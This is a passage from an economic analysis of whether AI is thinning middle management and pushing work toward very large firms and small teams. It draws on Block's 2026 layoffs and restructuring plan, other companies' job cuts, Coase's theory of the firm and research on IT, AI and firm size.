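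The main estimates also don't isolate coordination roles. The payroll study's most striking result concerns workers in their early twenties, few of whom run projects or departments. Among experienced workers, a flat overall trend could combine very different outcomes for project managers and programmers.

Surveys cover management more directly but are weaker evidence. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry in which about 41% of employees said their company had trimmed management layers the year before. Employees can notice that a manager has gone without knowing why, and a company that removed one layer in one department would count the same as one that removed layers everywhere.

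The seven ranks in Hosseini and Lichtinger's existing data include separate ones for managers and directors. Researchers could repeat their comparison for each rank to see whether the number of managers has fallen at firms that adopted generative AI. They could then split the managers by job title to distinguish project managers from, for example, sales managers.

### Fewer juniors now and fewer managers later

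A firm that hires fewer juniors may eventually run short of people to promote. For example, a firm that hires 20 graduates a year, promotes four from each year's group to management after five years, and keeps each manager for ten years will have 40 managers. If it cuts graduate hiring by a quarter and promotes the same proportion, it will eventually promote only three a year. The number of managers will stay at 40 for the first five years, then fall by one a year for ten years, to 30.

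The firm could avoid this by promoting four people from each group of 15, but it would have less choice. That could mean worse managers, and good managers have lasting effects on the careers of the people they manage. The firm could also recruit managers from other companies. This works well for a single firm, but if most firms stop training juniors, they will all be looking for the same experienced people.

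So far, promotions don't seem to have made up for the drop in junior hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that the share of juniors promoted each quarter at firms that adopted AI rose by 0.033 percentage points, or about 4%, from a typical level of about 0.8%. With 9% fewer juniors, the number of promotions would still be about 5% lower.

The juniors whom firms do hire may also learn less. Garicano and Rayo argue that juniors in effect exchange routine work for training. A new analyst prepares reports for a manager, who in return explains why a client rejected the last one. If AI prepares the reports, the firm gets less from the analyst and has less reason to train her. In a model by Ide and Marandon-Carlhian, automating entry-level work makes it harder for experts to pass on tacit knowledge and could reduce long-run growth.

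The firm would not face a shortage if it also needed fewer managers. In the example, a firm that could run with 30 managers would still have enough if it hired 15 graduates a year, provided they learned as much as before. A firm with fewer juniors also has fewer people to supervise. The average adopter has about 226 juniors, so a 9% reduction removes around 20 people, as many as two or three first-line managers would supervise with eight direct reports each. Senior employment could therefore start to fall some time after junior employment, even if AI never did any of a manager's work.

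Firms have to decide how many graduates to hire years before they know how many managers they will need. If people take five years to reach management, the hiring cuts that began in 2023 will not reduce the supply of new managers until about 2028.

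## What companies that cut management layers have done

On 26 February 2026 Jack Dorsey's company Block, which owns Square and Cash App, announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs. Dorsey told shareholders that AI tools had changed what it takes to build and run a company. Kurtenbach (2026) reported that Block's shares rose more than 20% before the market opened the next day. Just under five weeks later, Dorsey and the investor Roelof Botha set out their plan for a new structure in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*.

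### Hierarchy as a way of routing information

Dorsey and Botha begin with the Roman army. Eight soldiers shared a tent under a leader, ten of these groups made up a century of 80 men, and larger units built up to a legion of about 5,000. At each level a commander collected reports from below and passed orders down. Dorsey and Botha say armies needed so many levels because one person can manage only about three to eight others.

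After Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, Prussian reformers added a staff of officers who planned and coordinated instead of fighting. Dorsey and Botha regard these officers as the first middle managers. In the 1840s and 1850s, American railways hired army-trained engineers, who brought the same structure into business.

Dorsey and Botha think every large organisation faces a trade-off, because narrower spans of control mean more layers and slower information. They think Valve, Zappos and other flat firms ran into trouble because they had no way to route information without those layers, and that AI now provides one.

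Their plan depends on two "world models". The company model is a constantly updated picture of what staff are building, what is holding them up and where resources are going. Block's staff work remotely, so most of what they do leaves a record, such as messages, documents, code or recorded meetings. AI would assemble the picture from these records, and anyone could ask it questions instead of waiting for a manager to pass on the answer.

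The customer model uses payments to describe each shopper and business. Block often sees both sides of a sale, the buyer's through Cash App and the seller's through Square. Dorsey and Botha trust payment data more than surveys because people lie about what they want, while payments show how they actually spend their money.

Software would then use the customer model to combine Block's basic services into offers. For example, it might detect that a restaurant is nearing its usual quiet season and offer a short-term loan before the owner asks for one. If an offer required a service Block lacked, that service would go on the list of things to build. Product managers normally decide what goes on that list, so the plan would automate part of their judgement as well as the relaying of information.

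Three roles would remain:

- **Individual contributors** build and run the services. Dorsey includes salespeople and designers as well as engineers.
- **Directly responsible individuals** take charge of a problem, such as why a certain kind of merchant is leaving, for perhaps 90 days. They can call on people from several teams.
- **Player-coaches** develop other people's skills while still writing code or designing products themselves.

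Most of the middle layer's work would remain under this plan. The company model would take over collecting information and much of the monitoring, but the directly responsible individuals would allocate people and handle exceptions, and the player-coaches would develop staff. Dorsey and Botha don't explain who decides when two directly responsible individuals want the same lending engineers in the same month. If Dorsey or one of his deputies decides, some decisions would move up the hierarchy instead of out to the staff.

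### What Block has not yet shown

Dorsey and Botha say Block is in the early stages of the change and expect parts of it to break before they work. In Sequoia's *Jack Dorsey*, a podcast interview with both men, Dorsey called models that can predict what will happen in the company or to its customers "very much a research bet". He would eventually like player-coaches to be assigned to people without being their bosses, but for now staff still report to them.

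Both men have an interest in the argument, though it may still be right. Botha is a partner at Sequoia Capital, which invested in Block years ago, and he is Block's lead independent director, according to Payments Dive. He was on the board that supported the job cuts. Block would also gain if other companies believed the argument, because it has begun to sell the tools it uses. Dorsey has launched Builderlab, a platform on which other companies' staff can work alongside AI agents, the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in November in *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026).

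Dorsey told Sequoia that at most about five people stood between him and any other employee. He wanted to reduce that to two or three during 2026 and, ideally, to have all 6,000 employees report to him. The table shows what each structure would require if every branch of the company had the same depth.

| People between Dorsey and each employee at the bottom | Average span of control | Managers, including Dorsey |
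|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | about 1,500 |
| 3 | 8.5 | about 700 |
| 2 | 18 | about 340 |
| 0 | 6,000 | 1 |

Five layers is the maximum depth, so Block probably has fewer managers than the first row suggests. Getting down to two layers would require managers to average about 18 direct reports, more than twice the upper limit of eight that Dorsey and Botha give for a human leader. They would reply that the limit comes from the effort of passing on information, and that AI removes that effort. If the limit also comes from coaching people and settling disputes, as Farach's floor on supervision implies, the company model would raise it by less.

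The February cut doesn't seem to have made Block much flatter. Dorsey said the company had capped its layers at "me plus four" before the cut, so having about five layers afterwards is no improvement.

Block also did not set out to remove managers in particular. Dorsey asked his team how few people they would need to keep the service running, satisfy regulators, and keep growing while they rebuilt the company around AI. In *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026), Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance and operating chief, gave a similar list and added that there was no overall target for the size of the cut. Neither separated managers from other staff. If Block cut both groups by 40%, its managerial intensity would not change.

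### Block after the cut

Block made the decision in less than three weeks, and it made some mistakes. Within a month it had rehired about four of the people it had dismissed, one of whom said the company had blamed a clerical error, according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026). In *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process* (Burleigh, 2026), Dorsey said the plan had kept some spare staff in case the company made mistakes, "which we did." The small number of rehires, out of more than 4,000 dismissals, is a poor measure of how many cuts were mistakes, because a company may be embarrassed to ask people back and some will have found other work.

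WIRED's *Inside the Rolling Layoffs at Jack Dorsey's Block* draws on interviews with seven current and former employees, who spoke after Block dismissed hundreds of people in early February but before its main cut. They described widespread anxiety about performance and said the company required them to use generative AI. One employee complained to Dorsey at a company meeting that morale was the worst in four years. These seven people may not be typical, since they chose to talk to a reporter, and morale would be low during layoffs whatever the technology.

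Block's own figures are much more favorable. In a letter to shareholders in May, Block (2026) reported that each engineer was making over 2.5 times as many changes to its working software as in January. If the number of engineers had also fallen by 40%, total changes would be up by about half. But a count of changes doesn't measure their value, and engineers with AI tools may just make more small ones. In August, Dorsey said Block was developing and releasing products faster than before (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*).

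Gross profit, which is revenue minus direct costs, also rose, by 22% in the third quarter compared with a year earlier. At an investor day in November 2025, three months before the cut, Block forecast gross profit of $11.98 billion for 2026, according to *Jack Dorsey's Block looking to cut up to 10% of workforce*, an article in The Block, an unrelated news site. By November 2026, Block had raised the forecast to $12.63 billion, about 5% more than it had expected to make with 10,000 people.

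Block's growth is weak evidence about the effects of its hierarchy. Shaju and Srivastava (2026), in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, attributed the growth to Cash App and steady consumer spending. Adjusted operating income, a measure of profit that leaves out some one-off costs, rose 92% to $923 million. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026), almost all of this came from Cash App's lending, which grew 40% to $19 billion in the quarter.

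That account probably understates how much lower costs helped. Block expects the February cut to save $800–900 million a year, or $200–225 million a quarter. If the full savings had already arrived, they would make up about half of the $442 million increase. Any company that dismisses 4,000 people saves their salaries, whether or not AI takes over their work. The test is whether the business suffers later, and some damage could be slow to appear. Loan losses, for example, are already rising, and a lender that has cut too many risk staff might not find out until its borrowers stop paying.

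In February, Dorsey argued for a single large cut, saying that repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. But on 4 November Block told more employees that it was eliminating their jobs, according to a message seen by Business Insider and described in Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*. Block has not disclosed how many employees were affected. The message covered customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content. It referred to better tools for routine tasks and to changes in reporting lines, but didn't mention AI by name. These departments do a lot of routine work, so the November cuts look more like ordinary automation than the removal of a management layer.

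### Amazon, Cloudflare and Visa

*Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026) puts the number of technology workers affected by layoffs this year at about 196,000, of which Block accounts for roughly one in fifty. Other companies have given quite different reasons for their cuts.

| Company | Size of cut | Stated reason | What is known about management posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block, February 2026 | Over 4,000 jobs, more than 40% | AI lets smaller, flatter teams do more | No separate figure |
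| Amazon, late 2025 | 14,000 corporate jobs | Less bureaucracy and fewer layers | Managers were a target, but no separate figure |
| Cloudflare, 2026 | About 20% of staff | A shift from "measurers" to people who build and sell | Middle managers were one of five groups named |
| Visa, July 2026 | About 2,600 jobs, 7% | Money for other kinds of growth | Mainly technology and product teams |

Amazon is the clearest case of a company that targeted management layers. Munis (2026) reports in *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete* that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained about "well-intentioned" middle managers who wanted to leave their mark on everything. He wanted employees to move faster and take more ownership of their work.

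Jassy's complaint doesn't depend on AI. If a team needed three managers to approve a change to a web page, and each took two days, Amazon would save up to six days by removing the approvals, even if no software replaced them. Dorsey argues that managers' work is useful but machines can now do it more cheaply, while Jassy argues that some of the work was slowing everyone down and should stop. Both arguments put pressure on the middle layer, but technology is the cause only in Dorsey's.

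Meta has gone further in its AI team, which Munis reported has 50 employees for every manager. At that ratio, 1,000 employees need 20 managers, compared with 125 if each manager had eight direct reports. But highly paid AI researchers may need unusually little supervision, so the ratio might not work in a billing office.

Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, cut its staff while its revenue was at a record high. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that most of those who left were "measurers", a group he said included middle managers and people in finance, legal work, internal auditing and revenue recognition (deciding when to count a sale as income). He kept the engineers and salespeople. Goldman points out that this contradicts the common belief that AI threatens software engineers most because it writes code well.

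Prince's term fits the argument about the middle layer better than anything in Block's filings, because monitoring is one of that layer's main functions. But an internal auditor monitors without managing anyone, and a manager at Cloudflare may have led engineers. Without numbers for each of the five groups, we can't tell whether Cloudflare cut a layer of management or mostly shrank its finance and legal departments. Prince also said Cloudflare had a record number of open positions in areas that drive growth, so total employment might recover even if the jobs it cut don't return.

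PYMNTS's *Visa Cuts 2,600 Tech Jobs to Fund Stablecoin and B2B Growth* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that most of the job losses at Visa were in technology and product teams. Cloudflare kept these kinds of employees. Visa and Block are both payments companies and made their cuts within five months of each other, but only Block presented its cut as a new way to organise a company.

### Other reasons for the cuts

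Many people doubt that AI was the main reason for Block's cut, and over-hiring is the most obvious alternative explanation. Block grew from a few thousand employees in 2019 to about 13,000 in late 2023, when Dorsey wrote that the company had grown far faster than its business and revenue. It cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025. In 2026 Dorsey again admitted that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic, partly because it had built separate organisations for Square and Cash App. He said the company had corrected the over-hiring in 2024 and that it didn't explain the latest cut on its own.

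Ahuja told the sceptics to "look at the data". Block's gross profit per employee was about $500,000 in 2019 and stayed roughly the same while the company hired thousands of people. It then rose to about $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and Block's targets implied about $2 million for 2026. She suggests that the figure should have fallen during the hiring if the new employees had been unnecessary.

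This is a reasonable point about the years of rapid hiring, although a steady ratio could also mean that Block was overstaffed from the start. The jump to $2 million is much weaker evidence. In February Block expected gross profit to grow by 18%, and dividing 1.18 times the profit among 0.6 times the people gives 1.97 times as much per person. If the business grew as expected, the figure would nearly double whether AI had replaced the employees or they had never been needed.

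Higher interest rates are a less convincing explanation for Block's 2026 cut. They lead investors to favor current profits over future growth, which gives companies a reason to reduce staff. But rates rose in 2022 and 2023, which fits Block's January 2024 cut better than the much larger one in 2026.

The cost of AI itself could matter more at Amazon and Meta, which spend enormous sums on data centres and might cut managers to free up money, even if AI could do none of their work. Visa's cut also freed up money, but for other parts of the business. The cost of AI is a weaker explanation for Block, whose main AI agent, goose, works on top of existing language models.

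Finally, a company may cite AI as the reason for job cuts because it sounds better than the real one. Bloomberg's *Dorsey's 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) described the worry that companies were using AI to make ordinary cost-cutting look better. Block's shares rose 20%, which shows how well investors can respond to this explanation, although Block also reported strong results on the same day.

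The timing gives the sceptics some support. In early February Block was already planning to cut up to 10% of its staff as part of a broader reorganisation, according to *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026). Less than three weeks later the cut was four times as large and the stated reason was AI. Block's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a legal notice to investors, gives the purpose as matching the company's structure to its "operating model and strategic priorities" and mentions AI only in a passage about risks.

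That difference in wording is easy to exaggerate, because companies write these notices in cautious, standard language, and Block attached the shareholder letter that made the case for AI. It had also been developing goose since early 2024, so it did not invent an interest in AI to explain the layoffs. Dorsey says he and his colleagues changed their minds after trying much better coding tools over the Christmas holidays. This would explain why the plan grew so quickly, but it also means they chose the size of the cut before they had much experience running the company with those tools.

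These explanations can all be partly true. A company that hired too many people may not notice until a new tool makes it reconsider every job.

The best evidence would come from tracking what happened to the work of the people who left. Suppose Block dismissed a manager who had compiled a weekly report on three teams. If AI now compiles it and the teams rely on it, technology has replaced that part of the job. If an engineer compiles it, the company has only moved the work. If nobody compiles it and this causes no problems, the company didn't need the report, which fits over-hiring or Jassy's complaint about bureaucracy. Ahuja acknowledged that the remaining staff would have more work in the near term, so at Block some of the work has moved to other people.

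Comparing companies would also help explain the cuts. If over-hiring explains most of them, the companies that grew fastest in 2020 and 2021 should have cut the most, including those that hardly use AI. If companies are cutting jobs to raise money for data centres, the cuts should follow their capital spending. If AI is replacing managers, cuts should be deepest where staff were already using it for reporting and scheduling, and the posts shouldn't reappear two years later under new titles. Block says it records nearly everything its staff do, so it could compare its own departments better than most companies could, but it has not published such a comparison.

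### A forecast and a survey

In 2024 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2026 a fifth of organisations would use AI to remove more than half of their middle-management posts. If those organisations were of typical size, more than a tenth of all middle-management posts would disappear in two years. By comparison, the tracking software that Gulati and colleagues studied reduced managers' share of staff by about 3% at the firms that adopted it.

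Gartner's forecast looks far too high now that its deadline is almost here. No available count shows how many organisations fit its description, but Goldman wrote in June that flattening was still far from mainstream. Andy Williamson, who runs a training company, told her that the largest changes were mostly at companies with advanced technology, and that most organisations were at an early stage with AI.

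Even Block might not meet Gartner's description, which requires removing more than half of management posts. If managers made up a fifth of Block's 10,000 staff and lost their jobs at the same rate as everyone else, the company would have removed 800 of 2,000 management posts, or 40%. Few companies have made deeper cuts than Block, so it is hard to believe that one organisation in five has removed more than half.

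In Korn Ferry's survey of 15,000 professionals around the world, 41% said their companies had trimmed management layers. This does not show that Gartner's forecast was right, because Gartner's figure is a share of organisations, while Korn Ferry's is a share of employees, and large companies employ many more of them than small ones do. If one company with 4,100 employees removed a layer and 590 companies with ten employees each did not, 41% of the employees would report a cut, although fewer than one company in 500 had made one.

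The survey suggests that many more companies have cut management layers than the few that made headlines. It doesn't show how large the cuts were, what caused them, or whether the companies added layers elsewhere. A figure for one year also can't show a trend, and companies were removing layers long before generative AI. It would be more useful to ask the companies themselves how many managers they had at each level before and after the cuts, and who or what now does those managers' work.

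When Dorsey announced the cut, he predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion and make similar changes within a year (Fortune, 2026), which means by February 2027.

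## Why work may divide between large institutions and small teams

The last premise of the argument about the middle layer is that work will move towards very large institutions and very small teams, and away from mid-sized organisations. "Middle" here refers only to size, so a company with 300 employees is in the middle even if it has hardly any managers. The premise depends largely on the cost of coordination, which economists have used to explain the size of firms since the 1930s.

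### Where a firm stops growing

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate what people produce. He answered that using a market has costs, because a buyer has to find out prices and then negotiate a contract for each purchase. An employer makes one contract with each worker, who agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. A hospital can therefore move its project manager from billing to the pharmacy without negotiating a new price.

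Organising work inside a firm also has a cost, which Coase expected to rise as the firm grew. The people in charge make worse use of staff and equipment when they have more to organise, especially if the activities are far apart or very different. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying it out on the market or leaving it to another firm.

For example, a hospital can run support activities such as cleaning and payroll itself, or buy them from suppliers. Assume that only the cost of coordination differs. Coordinating the first activity inside the hospital costs $100 a week, the second $200, the third $300 and so on. Managing a contract with a supplier costs $500 a week. The hospital runs five activities itself and buys the rest.

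| | Cost of coordinating the *n*th activity inside | Cost of managing each contract | Activities the hospital runs itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before new technology | $100 × *n* | $500 | 5 |
| Technology halves the inside cost | $50 × *n* | $500 | 10 |
| Technology halves both costs | $50 × *n* | $250 | 5 |
| Technology halves the inside cost and cuts the contract cost by 80% | $50 × *n* | $100 | 2 |

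Cheaper coordination can make a hospital larger or smaller, or leave it the same size. Coase wrote that the telephone would tend to make firms larger because it made distant operations easier to organise. In a footnote he added that most inventions change both the cost of organising work within a firm and the cost of using markets, and that the telephone would make firms smaller if it reduced the cost of using markets by more.

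AI also affects both costs. A system that summarises staff messages makes it cheaper for the hospital to do its own billing, and one that compares bids and checks suppliers' invoices makes it cheaper to buy billing from someone else. If the hospital bought billing, it would no longer need a manager for its billing clerks, but somebody would still have to coordinate with the supplier, for example when it announced a delay.

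### Forecasts that computers would favour markets

In *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies* (1986; full article 1987), Malone, Yates and Benjamin predicted that computers would shift the balance from in-house production towards markets. They reasoned that an outside supplier can usually produce more cheaply than a firm's own department, because many buyers share its staff and equipment. But coordinating with a supplier costs more, since the buyer has to find one and guard against being cheated. Computers reduce coordination costs both within firms and between them, but they save more on dealings with suppliers because those costs are higher to begin with.

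Suppose a service costs a firm $100 to produce and $15 to coordinate, or $115 in total. A supplier can produce it for $80, but coordinating with the supplier costs $40, so the total is $120 and the firm does the work itself. If computers halve both coordination costs, the totals become $107.50 and $100, and the firm switches to the supplier. Halving both costs did not change the hospital's choice in the earlier example because production cost the same inside and outside.

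Malone and colleagues expected exceptions for products that are complicated to describe or made for one particular buyer. A new billing system for one hospital, unlike a cleaning contract, is hard to specify, so its designers need to work closely with the people who will use it.

Malone and colleagues' most striking example was the airline industry, where computerised reservation systems had raised travel agents' share of bookings from 35% to 70%. Those agents were intermediaries too, and online booking later took over much of their work. Malone and colleagues had also described the next step, in which a traveller's own "automated buyers' agents" would compare flights based on the traveller's preferences.

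*Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (1994) compared investment in information technology (IT) across US industries with four measures of firm size, including employees and sales per firm. Average firm size fell after an industry invested in IT, and the fall was largest two to three years later, perhaps because firms needed time to reorganise. But the average can also fall when small firms enter an industry, even if no existing firm shrinks.

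The data covered 1976 to 1989, and the pattern has since reversed. Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues (2023) report in *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* that the average US firm has grown significantly, particularly in finance and real estate, wholesale, retail and services. Brynjolfsson also worked on the 1994 paper. He and his colleagues now think that early computers mainly made it cheaper to deal with other firms, while later systems such as ERP software and cloud computing mainly made it cheaper for headquarters to manage distant branches.

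This explanation is reasonable, but researchers arrived at it after the trend had changed. Coase's theory is consistent with both periods, so we can't use it to predict whether AI will make firms larger or smaller.

### AI agents in markets

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when AI agents buy and sell on people's behalf. The main costs of using a market come from learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them, and agents may be able to do all of this cheaply. The researchers expect this to change which activities firms do themselves and which they buy. A four-person business might use agents to find and manage suppliers for payroll, legal work and purchasing, where a larger company would have a department for each.

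Agents should do this best when their client's wishes are simple. In Shahidi and colleagues' example of a house sale, the seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while the buyer may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the size of the kitchen, and may not be able to list them all. By the same reasoning, an agent could soon buy a hospital's printer paper, but choosing its billing system would be much harder.

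Making transactions easier can also create more work. If 50 hospitals each ask three suppliers for a bid, the suppliers prepare 150 bids. If agents make asking almost effortless and each hospital asks 40 suppliers, the suppliers prepare 2,000 bids for the same 50 contracts. Something similar is already happening in hiring, where AI makes applications easy to write and employers have more of them to read. Suppliers might respond by using agents to write the bids or by charging for them.

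Small businesses would also depend on whoever controls the marketplace. A business's own agent can compare several marketplaces, but any of them might restrict its access. A marketplace's agent may work better there, but it may also steer customers towards whatever earns the marketplace most. If most small firms ended up using marketplace agents, these agents could increase both the number of small sellers and the power of a few very large companies.

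Shahidi and colleagues present no new data and leave the overall effect open. They note that many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, which largely didn't happen. Andrey Fradkin, one of the co-authors, works for Amazon, which runs a marketplace of this kind, although he and his colleagues say the views are their own.

### The case for small teams

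Small teams need less coordination because the number of pairs of people grows much faster than the number of people. A team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so fifteen people form 105 pairs and four form 6. If AI let four people do the work of fifteen, the team would lose 73% of its members but 94% of its pairs.

Few teams of fifteen maintain all 105 possible working relationships, because they have a coordinator. If one member keeps the other fourteen aligned, the team can manage with 14 relationships, and that reduction may well justify her salary. In a team of four, a coordinator would only reduce six relationships to three, so the team hardly needs one. Shrinking a team can therefore remove a coordination role even if AI does none of the coordinator's work.

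AI agents need coordination too. If each of the four people directs ten agents, and each agent deals only with that person, the team has 46 relationships (6 between people and 40 between a person and an agent). If all 44 people and agents had to keep their work consistent with one another, there would be 946. McKinsey's Rob Levin described a few people managing dozens of agents, which would be possible only if the agents could work on separate tasks or software kept their work consistent.

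The best experimental evidence that AI can stand in for a colleague comes from Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 791 of its employees, run between May and July 2024. They spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units, such as baby care or grooming. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from a commercial job and one from research and development. Experts scored the proposals without knowing who had written them or whether AI had helped.

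| | Average quality, compared with working alone without AI | Share of proposals in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, without AI | – | 5.8% |
| Pair, without AI | 0.24 standard deviations higher | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | 0.37 standard deviations higher | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | 0.39 standard deviations higher | 15.0% |

On average, one person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. When one person already had AI, adding a second person barely changed the average quality.

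AI also did some of the work of bringing departments together. Without it, commercial staff working alone tended to propose commercial ideas, and researchers technical ones. With AI, this difference largely disappeared. When employees who seldom worked on new products worked alone with AI, their proposals were about as good as those of pairs that included someone more experienced.

A colleague seemed more valuable for producing outstanding ideas. Only pairs with AI were significantly more likely than people working alone without AI to produce a proposal in the top tenth. But a pair uses twice as many people. If two employees worked separately with AI and each had a 7.7% chance of producing such a proposal, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 14.8%, almost the same as the pair's 15%.

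The company would still have to recognise the better proposal, and AI users were worse at a similar task. Each participant or pair began with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, while individuals and pairs with AI did so roughly 37% of the time. Dell’Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI may have agreed too readily with its users, or that people may have understood ideas less deeply when AI helped write them.

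The experiment is weaker evidence about replacing a team of fifteen. It compared one person with two, and the pairs may have worked together less well than established colleagues would. Participants also only had to write a proposal, not make the product, test its safety or persuade shops to stock it. The model they used is now old, and a newer one might do better at the same task, but it wouldn't remove these other steps.

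The participants also worked for a company with around 7,000 research and development staff, which could do the rest of the work. AI could therefore lead large companies to organise their staff into small teams, as Block plans to do, without helping small companies.

### The advantages of size

Large institutions can spread their fixed costs, which stay the same however much they sell, over many customers. A company that processes hospital bills needs a secure computer system and permission to handle patients' records whether it serves one hospital or a hundred. If these cost $1 million a year, the cost per hospital falls from $1 million with one customer to $10,000 with a hundred. Data, computing power and a sales network often work in a similar way. So does trust, since a hospital will be more willing to give its records to a company that many other hospitals have used for years.

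Large firms can also copy their best methods from one place to another, an advantage that Brynjolfsson and colleagues emphasise. In their model, a firm's branches have different costs, and IT closes part of the gap between each branch and the cheapest one. For example, three branches might have costs of $10, $14 and $18 per unit. If IT closes half of each gap, the costs become $10, $12 and $14, and the average falls from $14 to $12. A firm with a single branch can't save money this way, while a firm with 300 branches pays no more for the system than a firm with three and can use it in a hundred times as many places.

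Walmart, the best-known case, used IT to manage its supply chain and quickly copy its way of running a shop. Its market share rose from 9% in 1987 to about 30% around 2000. The pharmacy chain CVS used IT to run the same procedures in thousands of locations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the model using Census records on about 5,000 US firms. Firms with 1% higher IT intensity, a measure of how heavily a firm invests in IT, had sales more than $1 million higher. The effect was stronger for larger firms. Employment rose much less, and in stricter tests the increase disappeared. The researchers call this "scale without mass", meaning that a firm can sell far more without hiring many more people. Workers' share of what the firm earns also fell by about 0.1 percentage points for each 1% rise in IT intensity.

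These results support the idea that technology favours large firms, but they don't show that IT explains most of the growth in those firms' market share. In retail, the four largest firms' average share of an industry rose from 30% in the 1990s to above 40% in the 2010s, according to the researchers' summary in ProMarket. Yet their estimates link a 1% increase in an industry's IT intensity to only a 0.01% increase in the top four's share of sales. At that rate, doubling IT intensity would raise the share by no more than about one percentage point.

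Economists call firms that dominate their industries "superstar" firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite several papers, including one from 2020 by David Autor and others, that document how these firms have grown and pulled further ahead in industries that use a lot of IT.

Before ChatGPT, AI seems to have had a similar effect on sales but a different one on employment. In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) studied US public firms from 2010 to 2018, using the same approach as in their research on managers. Each additional standard deviation of growth in a firm's share of AI-skilled workers was associated with an extra 19.5% growth in sales and 18.1% in employment over the eight years. The link was much stronger at firms that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated.

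Sales and employment grew by nearly the same amount, so sales per worker hardly changed. Firms that invested in AI registered more trademarks and product patents, so Babina and colleagues think AI helped them grow mainly by making new products cheaper to develop. They suggest that large firms gained most because they had more data for AI to learn from. For example, a bank with ten million customers can test a new kind of loan far more thoroughly before offering it than a bank with ten thousand can.

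The timing makes it less likely that firms invested in AI because growth had given them more money to spend. Firms that invested were not already growing faster than others, and their extra growth came two to three years after they invested. The results also held when the researchers used firms' links to universities that were strong in AI research.

Even the smallest firms in this study were public companies, so it can't show how a four-person business would do. The technology has also changed. A small team can now pay to use another company's language model, already trained on an enormous amount of data, instead of hiring AI specialists and collecting its own data.

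### Whether mid-sized organisations lose

A fixed cost can determine whether a small team or a large firm is more competitive. In a hypothetical market, three companies process insurance claims for hospitals. A team of four processes 200,000 claims a year at a running cost of $4 each. A mid-sized company processes 1 million at $4.70 each, and a large one processes 10 million at $5 each, because bigger companies spend more on coordination per claim. Each company also pays the same yearly fixed cost for licences, security checks and legal advice.

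| Yearly fixed cost | Team of four, cost per claim | Mid-sized company, cost per claim | Large company, cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $4.50 | $4.80 | $5.01 |
| $250,000 | $5.25 | $4.95 | $5.03 |
| $1,000,000 | $9.00 | $5.70 | $5.10 |

The team of four is cheapest when the fixed cost is below $175,000, the mid-sized company when it is between $175,000 and about $333,000, and the large company when it is higher. For the mid-sized company never to be cheapest, its running cost would have to be above about $4.82, much closer to the large company's than to the small team's. The claim that mid-sized firms lose out therefore depends on their having most of the coordination costs of large firms without enough customers to make up for them.

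Cheaper coordination alone doesn't produce this result, because it also helps mid-sized firms grow. If AI halves the two bigger companies' extra spending on coordination, running costs fall to $4.35 a claim for the mid-sized company and $4.50 for the large one. The team of four, which had little coordination spending to cut, is now cheapest only if the fixed cost is below $87,500. With a fixed cost of $250,000, the large company becomes slightly cheaper than the mid-sized one, at $4.53 a claim against $4.60. But if the mid-sized company can now handle twice as many claims without raising its running cost per claim, its total falls to $4.48 a claim and it is cheapest again.

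AI would hurt the mid-sized company more if it let the small team process more claims. If the same four people could process a million claims at $4 each, they would undercut the mid-sized company at its original size whatever the fixed cost, though they would probably still need many more hospitals to trust them.

The mid-sized company would also lose if only the large company could afford to reorganise around AI. If the large company's running cost fell to $4.50 and the mid-sized company's stayed at $4.70, the large one would be cheaper at every level of fixed cost. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether firms can rent the technology or have to build it. Shahidi and colleagues note that training the models behind AI agents has high fixed costs, while the costs of running the agents are mostly variable. A few companies train these models, and many others adapt them for particular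 uses.

Renting AI models spreads the cost of training them across thousands of firms, so size matters less for the firms that use them. It might also give a few model providers great power over everyone else, including the power to raise prices. But a firm can't rent everything it needs. A mid-sized company that pays for AI by the month may still need its own licence to handle patient records and its own reputation for keeping them safe.

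A mid-sized firm can also hire people who learned to use AI elsewhere. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, tracked AI specialists as they moved among more than 16,000 US companies between 2010 and 2023. Firms became more productive when they hired specialists from companies that had invested in AI. The benefit came mainly from people who had worked at firms that had few management layers and experimented rapidly. With earlier kinds of IT, useful knowledge had tended to spread from large firms with standardised procedures. If this difference lasts, the largest companies won't be the only places where people can get the best training for AI work, although they can still outbid other firms for those people.

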